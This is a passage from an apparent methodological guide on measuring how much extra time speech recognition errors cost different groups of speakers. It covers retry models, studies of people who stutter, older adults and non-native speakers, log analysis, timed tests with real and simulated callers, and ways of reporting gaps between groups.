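The pharmacy request has five words. If w is 5%, each attempt succeeds 77% of the time, and the speaker needs 1.29 attempts on average. If w is 15%, each attempt succeeds 44% of the time, and the speaker needs 2.25. Tripling the error rate multiplies the average number of extra attempts by about 4.3, from 0.29 to 1.25. For a ten-word request, the same change multiplies it by about six, from 0.67 to 4.08. If each attempt takes six seconds, the higher error rate adds an average of 5.8 seconds to the five-word request.

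These figures are an illustration, and real callers differ from the model in several ways.

### Errors that don't block the task

A command often works even when the transcript is wrong. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, asked 91 people who stutter to record voice assistant commands. They ran the recordings through Apple's recognizer, then checked whether the software that interprets requests still chose the right action. The table shows two of the model's predictions for the average number of attempts. The first is based on WER for a six-word command (the median length in the study), and the second sets p to the share of commands with the right action.

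| Stutter | WER | Wrong action | Attempts predicted from WER | Attempts predicted from wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4.8% | 4.9% | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| Moderate | 13.6% | 7.3% | 2.40 | 1.08 |
| Severe | 49.2% | 18.4% | 58 | 1.23 |

The prediction of 58 attempts is unrealistically high. WER is high in this group partly because the recognizer turns repeated syllables into extra words, which the assistant can often ignore. Among the 41 participants whose recordings Lea and colleagues annotated in detail, 81% of the errors were added words. An auditor should measure the share of commands that work and use it as p. People with a severe stutter would still need more than four times as many extra attempts as people with a mild one.

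Even 1.23 is probably too low, because Lea and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on how often commands succeed, and they tested recognition separately from whether the assistant cuts people off.

### Errors that come back

The model also treats attempts as independent. If a recognizer can't recognize the name Nkechi, it will probably fail on "call Nkechi on her mobile" every time. One wrong word in five is a WER of 20%, for which the model predicts about three attempts, but this caller could try thirty times without success.

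Averaging WER over speakers also hides some of the repeated attempts. If one speaker has a WER of 5% and another 25%, the model predicts 1.29 and 4.21 attempts per five-word command, an average of 2.75. Using their average WER of 15% gives only 2.25. Auditors should calculate attempts for each speaker before averaging.

Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001), in *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, applied an earlier form of the model to dictation and called constant accuracy a simplifying assumption. In their experiment with 15 people, repeating a misrecognized word worked 35% of the time, which implies almost three attempts per word. Spelling it aloud worked 82% of the time, or about 1.2 attempts. People still tended to repeat the word first, and switched to spelling or handwriting only after repetition had failed many times. Those accuracy figures are too old to use for current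 products, but the choice between repeating and spelling still affects how many attempts a person needs.

### Retry limits and giving up

Many phone lines transfer or disconnect a caller after a few failures. With a limit of three attempts, the five-word request takes an average of 1.28 attempts at a 5% error rate and 1.87 at 15%. The limit makes the system look fairer by lowering the ratio of extra attempts from 4.3 to 3.1, even though 17% of requests at the higher error rate now fail altogether, compared with 1% at the lower rate.

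Callers who give up early also lower the average number of attempts per request. Dividing all attempts, including those by callers who gave up, by the number of completed requests corrects for this. With the three-attempt limit and a 15% error rate, callers make an average of 1.87 attempts per request and complete 83% of requests. That gives 2.25 attempts per completed request, the same as without a limit. The correction is exact only if the chance of success is the same on every attempt, so an audit should also report the share of unfinished requests.

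### What people do on a retry

Most people in Liang and Wassink's survey said they repeat themselves when a system fails to understand them. Mahmood and colleagues' month-long study of older adults using Alexa shows how often retrying works. The study's recorders kept running for ten seconds after each exchange, so they also caught people's reactions.

About a quarter of all requests failed (632 of 2,552, counting every failed retry separately). Only 154 of these failures were speech recognition errors. Alexa did not detect the request in 69 of them, got the words wrong in 40, and captured only part of the request in 29.

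One participant asked about Joe Biden's family and parents. Alexa transcribed "virus family" instead and read out a passage about the Mayaro virus. Another participant tried to stop a ringing medication reminder by saying "I took my medicine", then "Yes, I took my medicine", then "Cancel medicine". The reminder stopped only after "Cancel the alert". Alexa had transcribed the earlier phrases correctly but did not treat them as instructions to stop. An audit of the recognizer shouldn't count those retries as recognition errors, although they take the user just as much time.

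The study's 346 original problems led to 446 retries. Readers can use the study's figures to calculate how often each retry succeeded.

| Retry | Number made | Problems resolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 238 | 107 | 45% |
| Second | 88 | 26 | 30% |
| Third | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| Fourth or later | 76 | 12 | 16% |

People needed 2.8 retries for each problem they resolved, compared with the 2.2 they would have needed if every retry had worked as often as the first. The lower success rate of later retries doesn't prove that repeating a request makes it harder to understand, because the easy problems drop out after the first retry. The table also includes failures of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate p for speech recognition alone.

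Between 20% and 30% of requests failed in each of the four weeks, and people did not get better at resolving the failures with practice. The study had no younger comparison group, so it can't show how much of this burden is specific to older people.

Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found a similar pattern on an experimental phone line for train times. The system got 43% of the travel details wrong in callers' first corrections, 57% in their second and 63% in their third. The figures for later corrections were uneven and came from few calls. About half of the corrections sounded exaggerated, as if the caller were speaking to someone hard of hearing, compared with 12% of other turns. The system misrecognized 70% of the exaggerated corrections and 52% of the others. The recognizer was a 1990s design, so an auditor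 would have to check whether exaggerated speech still causes errors in a current one.

Only 39% of the corrections were plain repeats. Callers left something out in 32% and rephrased the request in 19%. When the system asked callers to repeat themselves, the share of plain repeats was 59%. The design of the conversation mattered even more than what the system said. Callers made 1.3 corrections per task when the system asked for each detail and confirmed it, and 7.1 when they could say anything at any time and the system confirmed nothing.

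A good follow-up question can also spare the user from repeating the whole request. In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023) gave Siri and Google Assistant requests that ended in gibberish. Sometimes the assistant asked only for the missing part. Siri, for example, responded to "call" plus gibberish with "Who would you like to call?" At other times, Siri told the user to try again. Google Assistant sometimes filled the gap with stored information; for example, it responded to a request for directions to an unintelligible street by giving directions to the user's home.

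In the model, a follow-up question that lets the speaker repeat only the wrong words avoids most of the extra speech. At a 15% error rate, repeating the whole five-word request until it works adds an average of 6.3 spoken words, while repeating only the wrong words adds 0.9. At a 5% error rate, the figures are 1.5 and 0.3. The gap between the two speakers therefore shrinks from 4.8 words to 0.6. The real saving would be smaller because each follow-up question takes time and the system has to know which word it got wrong.

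### Slower speech

An audit that only counts attempts will miss the extra time some people spend on each one. On the train line, corrections lasted 1.2 seconds longer on average than other turns. Native and non-native speakers made about the same number of corrections, but the non-native speakers' corrections were slower and longer relative to the first thing they said in the task. The two groups did not differ in this way in their other turns.

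People may also slow down before anything has gone wrong. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn, Mengesha and colleagues (2024) asked speakers to imagine asking the same kinds of question of a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. The speakers talked more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less. AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024) reports that the study included 19 Black or African American adults and 153 recordings. All the participants had previously had trouble with voice technology.

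Because nobody was listening, recognition errors during the experiment can't explain the change. The participants seem to have already had a way of talking to machines. Those who reported more recognition errors in daily life did not adjust their speech more. In Across Acoustics' *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?*, Cohn cautions that most participants reported being misunderstood most or all of the time, so the study had little variation for detecting such a link. She and Mengesha left real conversations, and what speakers change after a real error, for later work.

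Slowing down for a device isn't specific to African American English. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports that both age groups produced longer and higher-pitched utterances for a smart speaker than for a person. Cohn and colleagues had no group of white speakers, so their results can't show whether Black speakers slow down more, and only that difference would add to the time gap.

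The wording may change too. Cohn's examples are "Assistant, get weather in LA on Thursday" for the machine and a longer, chattier question for a father. A caller may speak more slowly but use fewer words, so the auditor should record the length of the whole request as well as the speaking rate.

### When the system stops listening too early

A voice assistant cuts people off if it doesn't wait long enough when they pause, but waiting too long makes everyone sit through the silence. In tests by Motta and Quaresma (2021), whose counts Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez reproduce, the assistant stopped listening halfway through a command 19 times and misrecognized words 12 times.

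Lea and colleagues tested software that its developers had set to cut off about 3% of requests from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of requests from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, and more than half of the requests from seven of them. Cut-offs were most common among people who often have blocks, in which speech stops while the person is still trying to say a word.

Being cut off can make a speaker's next attempt harder. In a survey of 61 people who stutter, also by Lea and colleagues, one participant said cut-offs created "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". About four in ten said voice assistants cut them off often or always.

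Lea and colleagues then made the software wait longer, using three settings based on recordings from a separate group of people who stutter. The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes that each attempt takes six seconds plus the median wait, and that every cut-off forces the person to start again.

| Setting | Requests cut off | Median wait after speech | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
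| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 8.5 s |
| Based on mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 8.1 s |
| Based on moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 8.4 s |
| Based on severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 9.2 s |

If the system waits longer, the average person in this group saves surprisingly little time but avoids many interruptions. Some people benefit much more. Someone who is cut off half the time under the standard setting would need 12.9 seconds per request.

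Applying the mild setting to everyone would be a poor way to close the gap. With 3% cut-offs, other users need about 6.6 seconds per request under the standard setting and would need at least 7.7 under the mild one. The gap would shrink from 1.8 seconds to 0.4 or less, mostly because other users would take longer. If an audit reported only the gap, this would look like a big improvement for people who stutter.

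A setting that each user can change avoids most of this problem. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research in which non-native speakers appreciated more time to take their turn, while native speakers found long pauses disruptive. The older adults in the Alexa study had a feature that gave them extra time to finish, and Alexa still caught only part of a request 29 times. Some phones let people hold down a button while they speak, so the phone doesn't have to detect when they have finished. All 27 people in the stuttering survey who used a device with this option found it useful. Callers on an ordinary phone line don't have such a button, so the length of time the system waits matters most for them.

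### Counting retries in product logs

Companies already search their logs for signs of failed requests. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) describes a system that groups one user's consecutive requests into sessions and flags those that seem to have left the user dissatisfied. It also covers the detection of rephrased requests. An auditor can adapt this approach:

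1. Take requests from the same account that follow one another within a set time, such as 60 seconds.
2. Link requests that seem to have the same goal, including rephrased ones.
3. Record the number of attempts, the time from the start of the first to the start of the last, and whether the last one worked.
4. Repeat the count with shorter and longer windows, such as 30 and 120 seconds, to see whether the result changes much.

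Some linked requests won't be retries. A person who says "next song" three times may want to skip three songs. On the train line, 29% of what callers said right after the system rejected an utterance was not a correction. Some callers asked for help or wanted to hear the question again.

Other retries won't show up at all. The person who went from "I took my medicine" to "Cancel the alert" had the same goal both times, but the two sentences share almost no words. Usage logs also tend to miss requests the device never detected. An auditor can't rely on complaints either, because the older adults reacted aloud to only 87 of the 632 failures. A user who silently gives up can look the same in the log as one who got what they wanted.

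The most serious problem for comparing groups is that the log contains the recognizer's transcript of each request. If someone repeats a sentence and the recognizer garbles it differently each time, the transcripts may look like unrelated requests. A count based on the log would then miss the most retries for the speakers whose speech the recognizer gets wrong most often.

The sound of the voice and other signals can improve the count, but they won't fix it completely. Litman and colleagues trained a program to identify corrections from features such as pitch, loudness, timing and the recognizer's confidence. It found 71% of the corrections, and 75% of the turns it flagged were corrections.

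An auditor should therefore have people listen to a random sample of calls from each group, including calls in which the program found no retries. Suppose the program flags 100 retries per 1,000 requests in both groups, and 75 of them are real. If it finds 80% of the real retries in one group and only 50% in the other, the true rates are about 94 and 150 per 1,000 requests. The flagged counts would be equal even though the second group repeats itself 60% more often.

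### When nobody has demographic labels

An auditor can use product logs to measure how much extra attempts vary across accounts, even though most logs don't record a caller's accent, ethnicity or disability. The auditor can calculate extra attempts per completed request for each account, then report the median, the 90th percentile and the share of all retries made by the tenth of accounts with the highest rates.

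An overall average can hide a badly served minority. Among the 41 people who stutter, the average WER was 25.4% but the median was only 10.8%, because a few people had very high error rates. A product team that looked only at the median would underestimate how badly the recognizer served those few.

A wide spread doesn't show that the recognizer is unfair to a particular group. Some accounts belong to people with noisy kitchens or complicated requests, and several people may share one device. Comparing accounts on the same type of request removes some of these differences. The auditor should also leave out accounts with very few requests, where two or three failures can produce an extreme rate by chance.

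To find out who the worst-served users are, the company can invite a random sample of accounts, plus extra accounts with many retries, to answer a voluntary survey about their language background and any speech disability. The auditor then has to weight the answers so that the extra accounts don't distort the result. People who have stopped using the product won't be in the log, so the company has to recruit them separately, for example for a timed test in which everyone attempts the same task.

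## Timing people and simulated callers on the same task

Product logs show how often people repeat themselves, but usually not what they wanted or which group they belong to. In a timed test, the auditor chooses both in advance, asking people from two groups to do the same task, such as refilling a prescription by phone, and measuring how long each person takes. Researchers also run such tests with simulated callers, where a language model generates the words and a synthetic voice speaks them.

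### Setting up the test

The auditor has to define a completed task by more than the caller's satisfaction. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer phoned fourteen voice agents about utility bills. The customer declared its goal met in 2,072 calls, but in 54% of these the agent had not done everything the task required. For example, an agent might say it had recorded a payment without recording the right amount. Human callers can't see the company's records either, so someone has to check them after every call.

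The steps leading to the result matter too. In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a workflow called TRACE for testing how voice agents cope with noise. A task succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal without doing anything prohibited. An agent fails if it sends a parcel to the wrong address, even if it then cancels that order and places the right one. It also fails if it guesses a street number it didn't hear, even if the guess is right. On a pharmacy line, success could mean one order for the right drug and dose, with no wrong order before it.

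The tasks should include the kinds of words that callers have to say on real calls, because some are far harder to recognize than others. Ray and Barres (2026), in *Tau-Elicitation*, had voice agents phone simulated customers to collect missing details. On the study's strictest measure, the agents got 60% of dates right but under 2% of medication names. A pharmacy would therefore learn little about refill calls from a test that asks callers only for a date of birth.

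If every participant calls as John Smith, the tasks stay identical, but the test leaves out the trouble that some people have getting the system to recognize their own names. An auditor can also run a version in which participants use their own names, and report the two sets of results separately.

Task instructions should not give participants the words to say. Wu, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction*, showed participants pictures of each task, so they had to find their own words and the non-native speakers did not have to read English first.

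The groups should be similar in age, experience with voice systems, familiarity with the task and phone line quality. The auditor should not match them on how fast they speak during the test, because slowing down for the machine is part of the extra time and effort being measured. Each group should also include people who have given up on voice systems, since they may lose the most time.

Even well-matched groups may differ in how long they take with a human listener, so each participant should also do an equivalent task with a person. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues, 2026), a small study, illustrates why. An observer with a stopwatch timed two hospital doctors as they wrote up consultations with simulated patients. One doctor was a native speaker of Swiss German, and the other was not a native German speaker.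 The table gives the median time each doctor spent per note.

| Method | Native speaker | Non-native speaker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictating to a secretary | 160 s | 310 s | 150 s |
| Dictating to Dragon, a speech recognition program | 294 s | 586 s | 292 s |
| Dictating to Whisper, with a language model drafting the note | 148 s | 287 s | 139 s |
| Recording the whole consultation, with a language model drafting the note | 99 s | 84 s | −15 s |

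With Dragon, the non-native speaker took 292 seconds longer than the native speaker, but also took 150 seconds longer with a secretary, so at most the other 142 seconds could be due to the recognizer. An auditor who timed only Dragon would have attributed the whole difference to it. The study had only one doctor of each kind, so its results can't be generalized to native and non-native speakers. Gładysz and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may come from typing speed or personal style.

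The start and end of timing need to be defined in writing. On a phone line, timing can start when the call connects and stop when the correct order is in the pharmacy's system, when the caller gives up or when the call reaches the time limit. Waiting time counts because a caller has to stay on the line. Gładysz and colleagues left out the time the software took to draft a note, which is reasonable for a doctor who can do something else meanwhile. Ivry and colleagues also recommend reporting premature replies separately, because an agent that interrupts people would otherwise seem to answer quickly.

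People and simulated callers should have the same limits on time and turns. Ray and Barres looked at 700 calls, found that nine in ten ended within 1.89 minutes, and set the limit at four minutes. An auditor should base the limit on the slowest group in a pilot, since a limit based on the fastest group would count slow callers as failures. If the real phone line transfers people after three failed attempts, the test should do the same.

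The log should record whether a caller gave up, ran out of time or lost the connection. In *Just Like This* (2026), an experiment with a graphics interface, participants who used speech alone reported leaving 19 of 36 trials unfinished. They abandoned four of these and ran out of time in the other 15, so counting only abandoned trials would have missed most of the failures.

The auditor can't tell from seconds alone what took the time, so they should also record how often the caller speaks and how many of those turns are repeats. TRACE includes a simple way to count extra turns. The auditor gives the agent the same request twice, once in the original recording and once in a damaged copy, and counts every turn the caller takes after the initial request.

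Ivry and colleagues illustrate this with a recorded request to deliver a parcel to 15 Oak Street and a copy in which silence replaces the word "fifteen". They use hypothetical numbers to show how the scoring works. Over ten recordings, the average number of extra turns rises from 0.1 with the originals to 0.8 with the copies, and successful deliveries fall from nine to six.

In two of the ten damaged calls, the user refuses to answer the agent's question. The average includes those turns, so it doesn't improve when people give up. In two others, the agent guesses the number and needs no extra turn. An agent that always guessed would have the lowest possible turn count, so the count is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

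An auditor could adapt the method by having people from two groups record the same request. But TRACE's example damages only the first request, not the user's later replies. A recognizer that handles someone's speech badly may get their replies wrong too, so the test should include replies in the speaker's own voice.

### Callers who give up

Suppose 100 people try to refill a prescription. Eighty finish in 90 seconds each, and 20 give up after 180 seconds. The average finisher took 90 seconds, but the group spent 80 × 90 + 20 × 180 = 10,800 seconds to get 80 refills. That is 135 seconds per completed task:

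time per completed task = total seconds spent by all callers / number of completed tasks

The choice of measure can hide most of a time gap. If 98 of 100 callers in the reference group finish in 85 seconds and two give up after 180, the finishers in the two groups differ by only 5 seconds, but the time per completed task differs by 46 seconds.

Under the simple retry model, the average caller would spend 135 seconds if everyone who gave up kept calling back. This figure falls when people give up sooner. If the 20 callers who gave up had hung up after 30 seconds, the group would have spent 97.5 seconds per refill, but just as many people would have gone without their medicine. The audit should therefore always report the share of completed tasks as well.

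Finding out what the 20 callers did next is better still. If each of them got the refill from a human operator after another 400 seconds, the group spent 18,800 seconds on 100 refills, or 188 seconds per refill.

These averages also don't show when people finish or give up, but survival analysis does. The method is common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends and researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Similarly, if a caller is still trying to refill a prescription at a three-minute limit, the auditor knows only that the task would have taken longer than three minutes. Survival analysis lets the auditor include that caller without counting the call as a success. The auditor can then estimate what share of callers are still without a result after 30 seconds, 60 seconds and so on, and draw a curve for each group.

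Callers who give up need to be treated differently from those who reach the limit. Callers often give up because the call is going badly, but the standard calculation assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed.

Suppose 50 of 100 callers finish within a minute, 25 then give up, and 20 of the remaining 25 finish in the second minute. The standard calculation applies that last group's 80% completion rate to the callers who gave up as well, so it gives an estimate of 90% finishing within two minutes, when only 70% do. The auditor should instead treat giving up as a second possible outcome (statisticians call this a competing risk) and plot the shares who have finished and given up separately.

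### Where to run the test

Researchers can easily give everyone the same task, phone and background noise in a laboratory, but people may persist longer there than they would at home. In *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users*, Masina, Orso and colleagues (2020) set no limit on attempts, and the experimenter gently encouraged participants to try again when a command failed. The study therefore can't show when people would have given up on their own.

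At home, people have their own reasons to continue or stop. Mahmood and colleagues' recordings of older Alexa users, for instance, included many errors that nobody tried to fix. But people at home also ask for different things, so a difference in time may come from the requests rather than from recognition errors. A good compromise is to give participants a set task and let them call from home on their own phones, with no researcher listening in.

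Simulated callers offer the most control, because an auditor can run thousands of calls and change only the voice, the background noise or the agent's instructions. But the results may not apply to people, and few human studies exist to check them against.

### Timed studies with real speakers

Wu and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. They asked 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers at a European university to complete the same 12 tasks in English with Google Assistant, six on a phone and six on a smart speaker. The native English speakers needed 2.29 commands per task and the Mandarin speakers 2.07, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Mandarin speakers still rated the work harder, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 120, compared with 27 for the native English speakers.

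This is some evidence against a large gap in repeated attempts, though 16 people per group are too few to rule out a modest one. The analysis also left out 45 tasks that participants did not complete, about half because of technical errors. If Mandarin speakers failed more often, the comparison excluded the cases in which they lost the most time and effort. Wu and colleagues did not compare times, so Mandarin speakers could have spoken more slowly or paused longer even if they gave the same number of commands. The higher workload may come partly from speaking a second language at all, and a matching task with a human listener would have shown whether it does.

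Masina and colleagues studied 16 Italians with motor impairments and related speech difficulties, who used Google Home to control lamps, a fan and a television. Participants succeeded in 58.5% of their attempts on average. Of the 182 errors, 75 involved the wrong sequence of words and 74 the wrong timing, such as starting a command before the device had responded to its wake phrase. Only 14 involved pronunciation. Researchers who play recorded sentences to a device, as in some earlier studies of speech disabilities, would miss most of these problems.

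One participant made 30 of the timing errors, so an average would describe few of the others well. The study had no comparison group, and it counted attempts rather than seconds. It also doesn't show how often the recognizer was at fault, because the researchers classified the errors by what the speaker did.

Other timed studies don't compare the relevant groups of speakers. *Analysis of Documentation Speed Using Web-Based Medical Speech Recognition Technology* was a randomized trial with 28 doctors, all native German speakers. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, a review about people with Parkinson's disease and similar speech problems, found only five eligible studies, three of which relied on surveys or interviews.

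No study seems to have timed enough people from two speaker groups on the same voice tasks, including those who gave up, to estimate how much longer one group takes than the other.

### What simulated calls have found

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on customer service tasks with simulated callers. For the 114 retail tasks, it compared calls in standard American voices with calls in a more varied set of voices, with no added noise on the line. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

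| Agent | Standard American voices | Varied voices | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | −11 |
| xAI | 48% | 30% | −18 |

The average drop was 10 points, compared with 4 points when the team added background noise and 7 points when it added interruptions and other natural turn-taking. Callers often failed at the start, when the agent had to identify them. Some agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller spelled them out.

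Ray and colleagues attribute the drop to accents but call the result "indicative rather than definitive" because the voices are synthetic. Another reason for caution is that the instructions for the varied voices changed more than the accent. The Bengali caller speaks slowly and is supposed to sound far away, the Senegalese caller is hurried and slightly annoyed, and one of the five is a white woman in her eighties with no stated accent. An agent might handle a distant voice badly whatever its accent.

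These success rates don't measure how much longer successful calls took. The paper also gives the time limit as 1,200 seconds (20 minutes) in one place and ten minutes in another. An auditor would have to settle which is right before repeating the test, because more slow calls fail under a shorter limit.

τ-Elicitation, the September 2026 test by Ray and Barres, examines the step of collecting details more closely. Each of its 200 main tasks is a short call in which the agent must record one missing detail exactly. Ray and Barres ran every task on an ordinary line, with heavy noise, and with interruptions and restarts. They tested four versions of voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, each with two sets of instructions, which makes 4,800 calls. A text-based agent completed all 200 tasks, so the failures came from speech rather than from the tasks themselves.

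The success rate varied widely with the caller's voice, though some of this variation is probably chance. On an ordinary line, the gap between an agent's best and worst voice was 15 percentage points for xAI, 27 for OpenAI and 28 for Google. If the 200 calls were split evenly, each of the five voices made about 40. Even if every voice had a true success rate of 50%, the best and worst would then differ by about 18 points on average. Only Google's agent showed a statistically clear difference among the five voices.

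The evidence is stronger for all the agents combined. Mildred, the elderly caller, succeeded significantly more often than the Bengali, Senegalese and Maharashtrian callers, but not significantly more often than the Chinese caller.

None of the agents asked for more spellings or read back more answers with the voice it served worst, though they did check more when the detail itself was difficult, such as a rare name. An agent that checks two callers equally often may take about as long with both and still record more wrong details for one of them. An audit of time alone would miss this disparity, because the agent didn't take the extra time that caller needed.

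Mispronunciation had the opposite effect. When Ray and Barres altered the audio so that the caller mispronounced something, success fell by only half a point, but the call took 26 seconds longer because the agent asked for more spellings. This is the clearest example so far of a delay that the success rate barely reflects, though it comes from scripted mispronunciations and a single simulator. A regional accent is not a mispronunciation, and it could add more or less time.

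In half of the calls, the agents followed a set routine of asking for the spelling, reading it back, correcting it and getting confirmation. With this routine, the share of tasks that succeeded under all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, and the average call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

Whether the routine saves callers time depends on how long a call takes without it. On an ordinary line, the routine raised average success from about 54% to 79%. If a failed call means starting again with the same chance of success, and the routine adds 25 seconds, it reduces the time per correct record whenever the original call takes more than about 54 seconds. For shorter calls, it improves accuracy but increases the time per correct record. Ray and Barres don't report whether it narrowed the gaps between voices, which is what someone auditing temporal taxation would most need to know.

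### How far to trust simulated callers

Simulated callers are cheap enough to make thousands of calls, and an auditor can repeat a test after every software update. But average results are more stable than the results of individual calls. When Ray and Barres ran the same 200 tasks three times with one agent, its success rate stayed between 74.5% and 77%, yet the outcomes of 86 tasks varied between runs. An auditor therefore needs more than a handful of simulated calls per voice.

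The simulated callers also make mistakes. Meyer and colleagues removed 305 of their 4,200 calls because the caller had skipped a request, supplied a figure it was supposed to ask for, or hung up while waiting. An auditor has to review a sample of calls to avoid counting these mistakes as the agent's failures.

The patience of simulated callers is a bigger problem for measuring time. Ray and Barres's caller spells accurately whenever the agent asks and corrects every wrong read-back. τ-Voice instructs its caller to end an unresponsive call after checking in twice without an answer. How often such callers give up therefore depends on the researchers' instructions.

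Real people come to the task with expectations formed elsewhere. In Liang and Wassink's survey, more than 80% of participants expected a speech recognizer to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, and many may lose patience with one that doesn't. As *MTVA-Bench* (2026) points out, real callers also hesitate on their own schedule and change their minds.

The best direct comparison with people used typed chats. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gave the same online shopping tasks to simulated users and to people in four countries. The customer service agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialect groups remained after the team controlled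 for age, education and experience with AI.

Simulated users were a worse substitute for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard English. Across tasks of different difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real people by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American English and 11.7 points for standard speakers. An audit that relied on simulated users would therefore be less accurate for one of the groups it most needed to assess. The simulated users were also about twice as likely as people to use a polite phrase or ask a question in a given turn.

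Everyone in that study typed, so speech recognition can't explain the 11-point difference. A voice agent could add recognition errors to problems that the language model already has with some people's wording. To separate the two, an auditor can have participants do one version of the task by voice and another by typing, then compare the size of the difference between groups in the two versions.

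A synthetic accent may also lack the features that confuse a recognizer in real speech. Ray and Barres state that their results are not evidence of differences between people or demographic groups. An auditor can still use simulated callers to find out which details an agent gets wrong, or whether a read-back routine is worth its 25 seconds on average. But the auditor has to time real speakers with a particular accent to find out how much time the routine saves them.

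## Comparing groups and reporting the gap

An auditor who has timed two groups on the same task has to decide how to summarize the difference, because the same times can make the gap look small or large depending on the summary. Few studies have timed people on voice tasks, so most of the real examples below compare error rates, which raise the same problems.

### Differences and ratios

If one group needs 60 seconds to refill a prescription and another needs 120, the difference is 60 seconds and the ratio is 2.0. If the pharmacy then adds a 25-second announcement to every call, the times become 85 and 145 seconds and the ratio falls to 1.7, though nobody is better off. A ratio can also rise when everyone benefits, as in Roll and Graham's comparison of Whisper models.

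*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* reports a result like the pharmacy's. After four-bit compression of Whisper-base, WER rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian speakers and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African speakers. The ratio of African to Canadian WER fell from 2.6 to 2.3, although both groups had more errors to correct and the difference grew from 15.3 to 15.5 percentage points.

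The difference is the better headline figure for lost time, but it can also mislead. If the pharmacy slowed down only the faster group, from 60 seconds to 100, the gap would shrink from 60 seconds to 20. Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow gap does not mean a system is fair if it works badly for everyone. Auditors should therefore report each group's time alongside any gap, and include the old times in a follow-up audit.

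### Averages, medians and the slowest tenth

Suppose ten people from each group call the pharmacy. Everyone in group A takes 60 seconds. In group B, nine people take 60 seconds and one, whose name the recognizer keeps getting wrong, takes 360. The median is 60 seconds in both groups, while the mean is 60 in group A and 90 in group B.

The median describes a typical caller, but it would stay the same if the unlucky caller spent an hour on the phone. The mean includes that caller's time, so it is the right figure for calculating a group's total lost time. But the mean would also be 90 seconds if everyone in group B took 90 seconds. Also reporting the time of the slowest tenth would distinguish these two cases.

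*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) suggests leaving out speakers with extreme error rates, because one unusual person can distort the result for a small group. That makes sense for researchers studying how a recognizer handles an accent in general. But in an audit of lost time, the excluded person may be the one who lost the most. A safer rule is to exclude a call only for a fault the auditor can identify, such as a dropped line, and to report the results with and without the excluded calls.

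### Which group to compare with

The choice of reference can change a reported gap by a third. When Veliche and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v2 on the Fair-Speech recordings, WER was 9.5% for Black speakers, 3.7% for Asian speakers, the best-served group, and about 5.6% on average over all recordings. Black speakers' WER was 5.8 points above the best-served group's but only 3.9 points above the average. The gap from the average is smaller mainly because Black speakers made 29% of the recordings and so raised the average. Their WER was 5.5 points higher than that of all other speakers combined.

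Using the best-served group as the reference shows what the product can already do. But a small group may come out best by luck, and a different group may come out best next year. Metzger and colleagues used the same standard accent as the reference within each dataset for all 16 recognizers, which made the gaps comparable over time. An auditor can do the same by choosing a large, well-served group before collecting any data and keeping it as the reference in later audits.

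With more than two groups, some researchers condense all the differences into one number. Lin and colleagues list several, including the largest gap between any two groups, the standard deviation across groups, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. These numbers can't replace a list of the groups and their times, because they don't show how many groups are slow. Suppose four groups take 60 seconds and a fifth takes 120, or four take 120 seconds and a fifth takes 60. In both cases, the largest gap is 60 seconds and the standard deviation is 24 seconds. The Gini coefficient is lower in the second case (0.09 against 0.13), although four groups are slow instead of one.

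### Counting people, not recordings

An auditor who collects 100 recordings from each of ten people learns a lot about those people but much less about the group they belong to. If the recognizer handles one person's voice badly, all 100 of that person's recordings will probably have more errors. Statistical methods that assume the recordings are independent will wrongly treat this as strong evidence about the group.

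Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with the same true error rate. Each group had 100 speakers who made 50 recordings each, and some speakers were harder to recognize than others. When the researchers ignored who had made each recording, 42.6% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant gap, when only about 5% should have. With 500 speakers and the same total number of recordings, 14.9% of studies found a false gap.

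They also compared men and women in two test sets of audiobook recordings, with 40 and 33 speakers. Under the usual method, men had a significantly lower WER in one set and a significantly higher WER in the other. Neither difference was significant once the analysis accounted for speakers.

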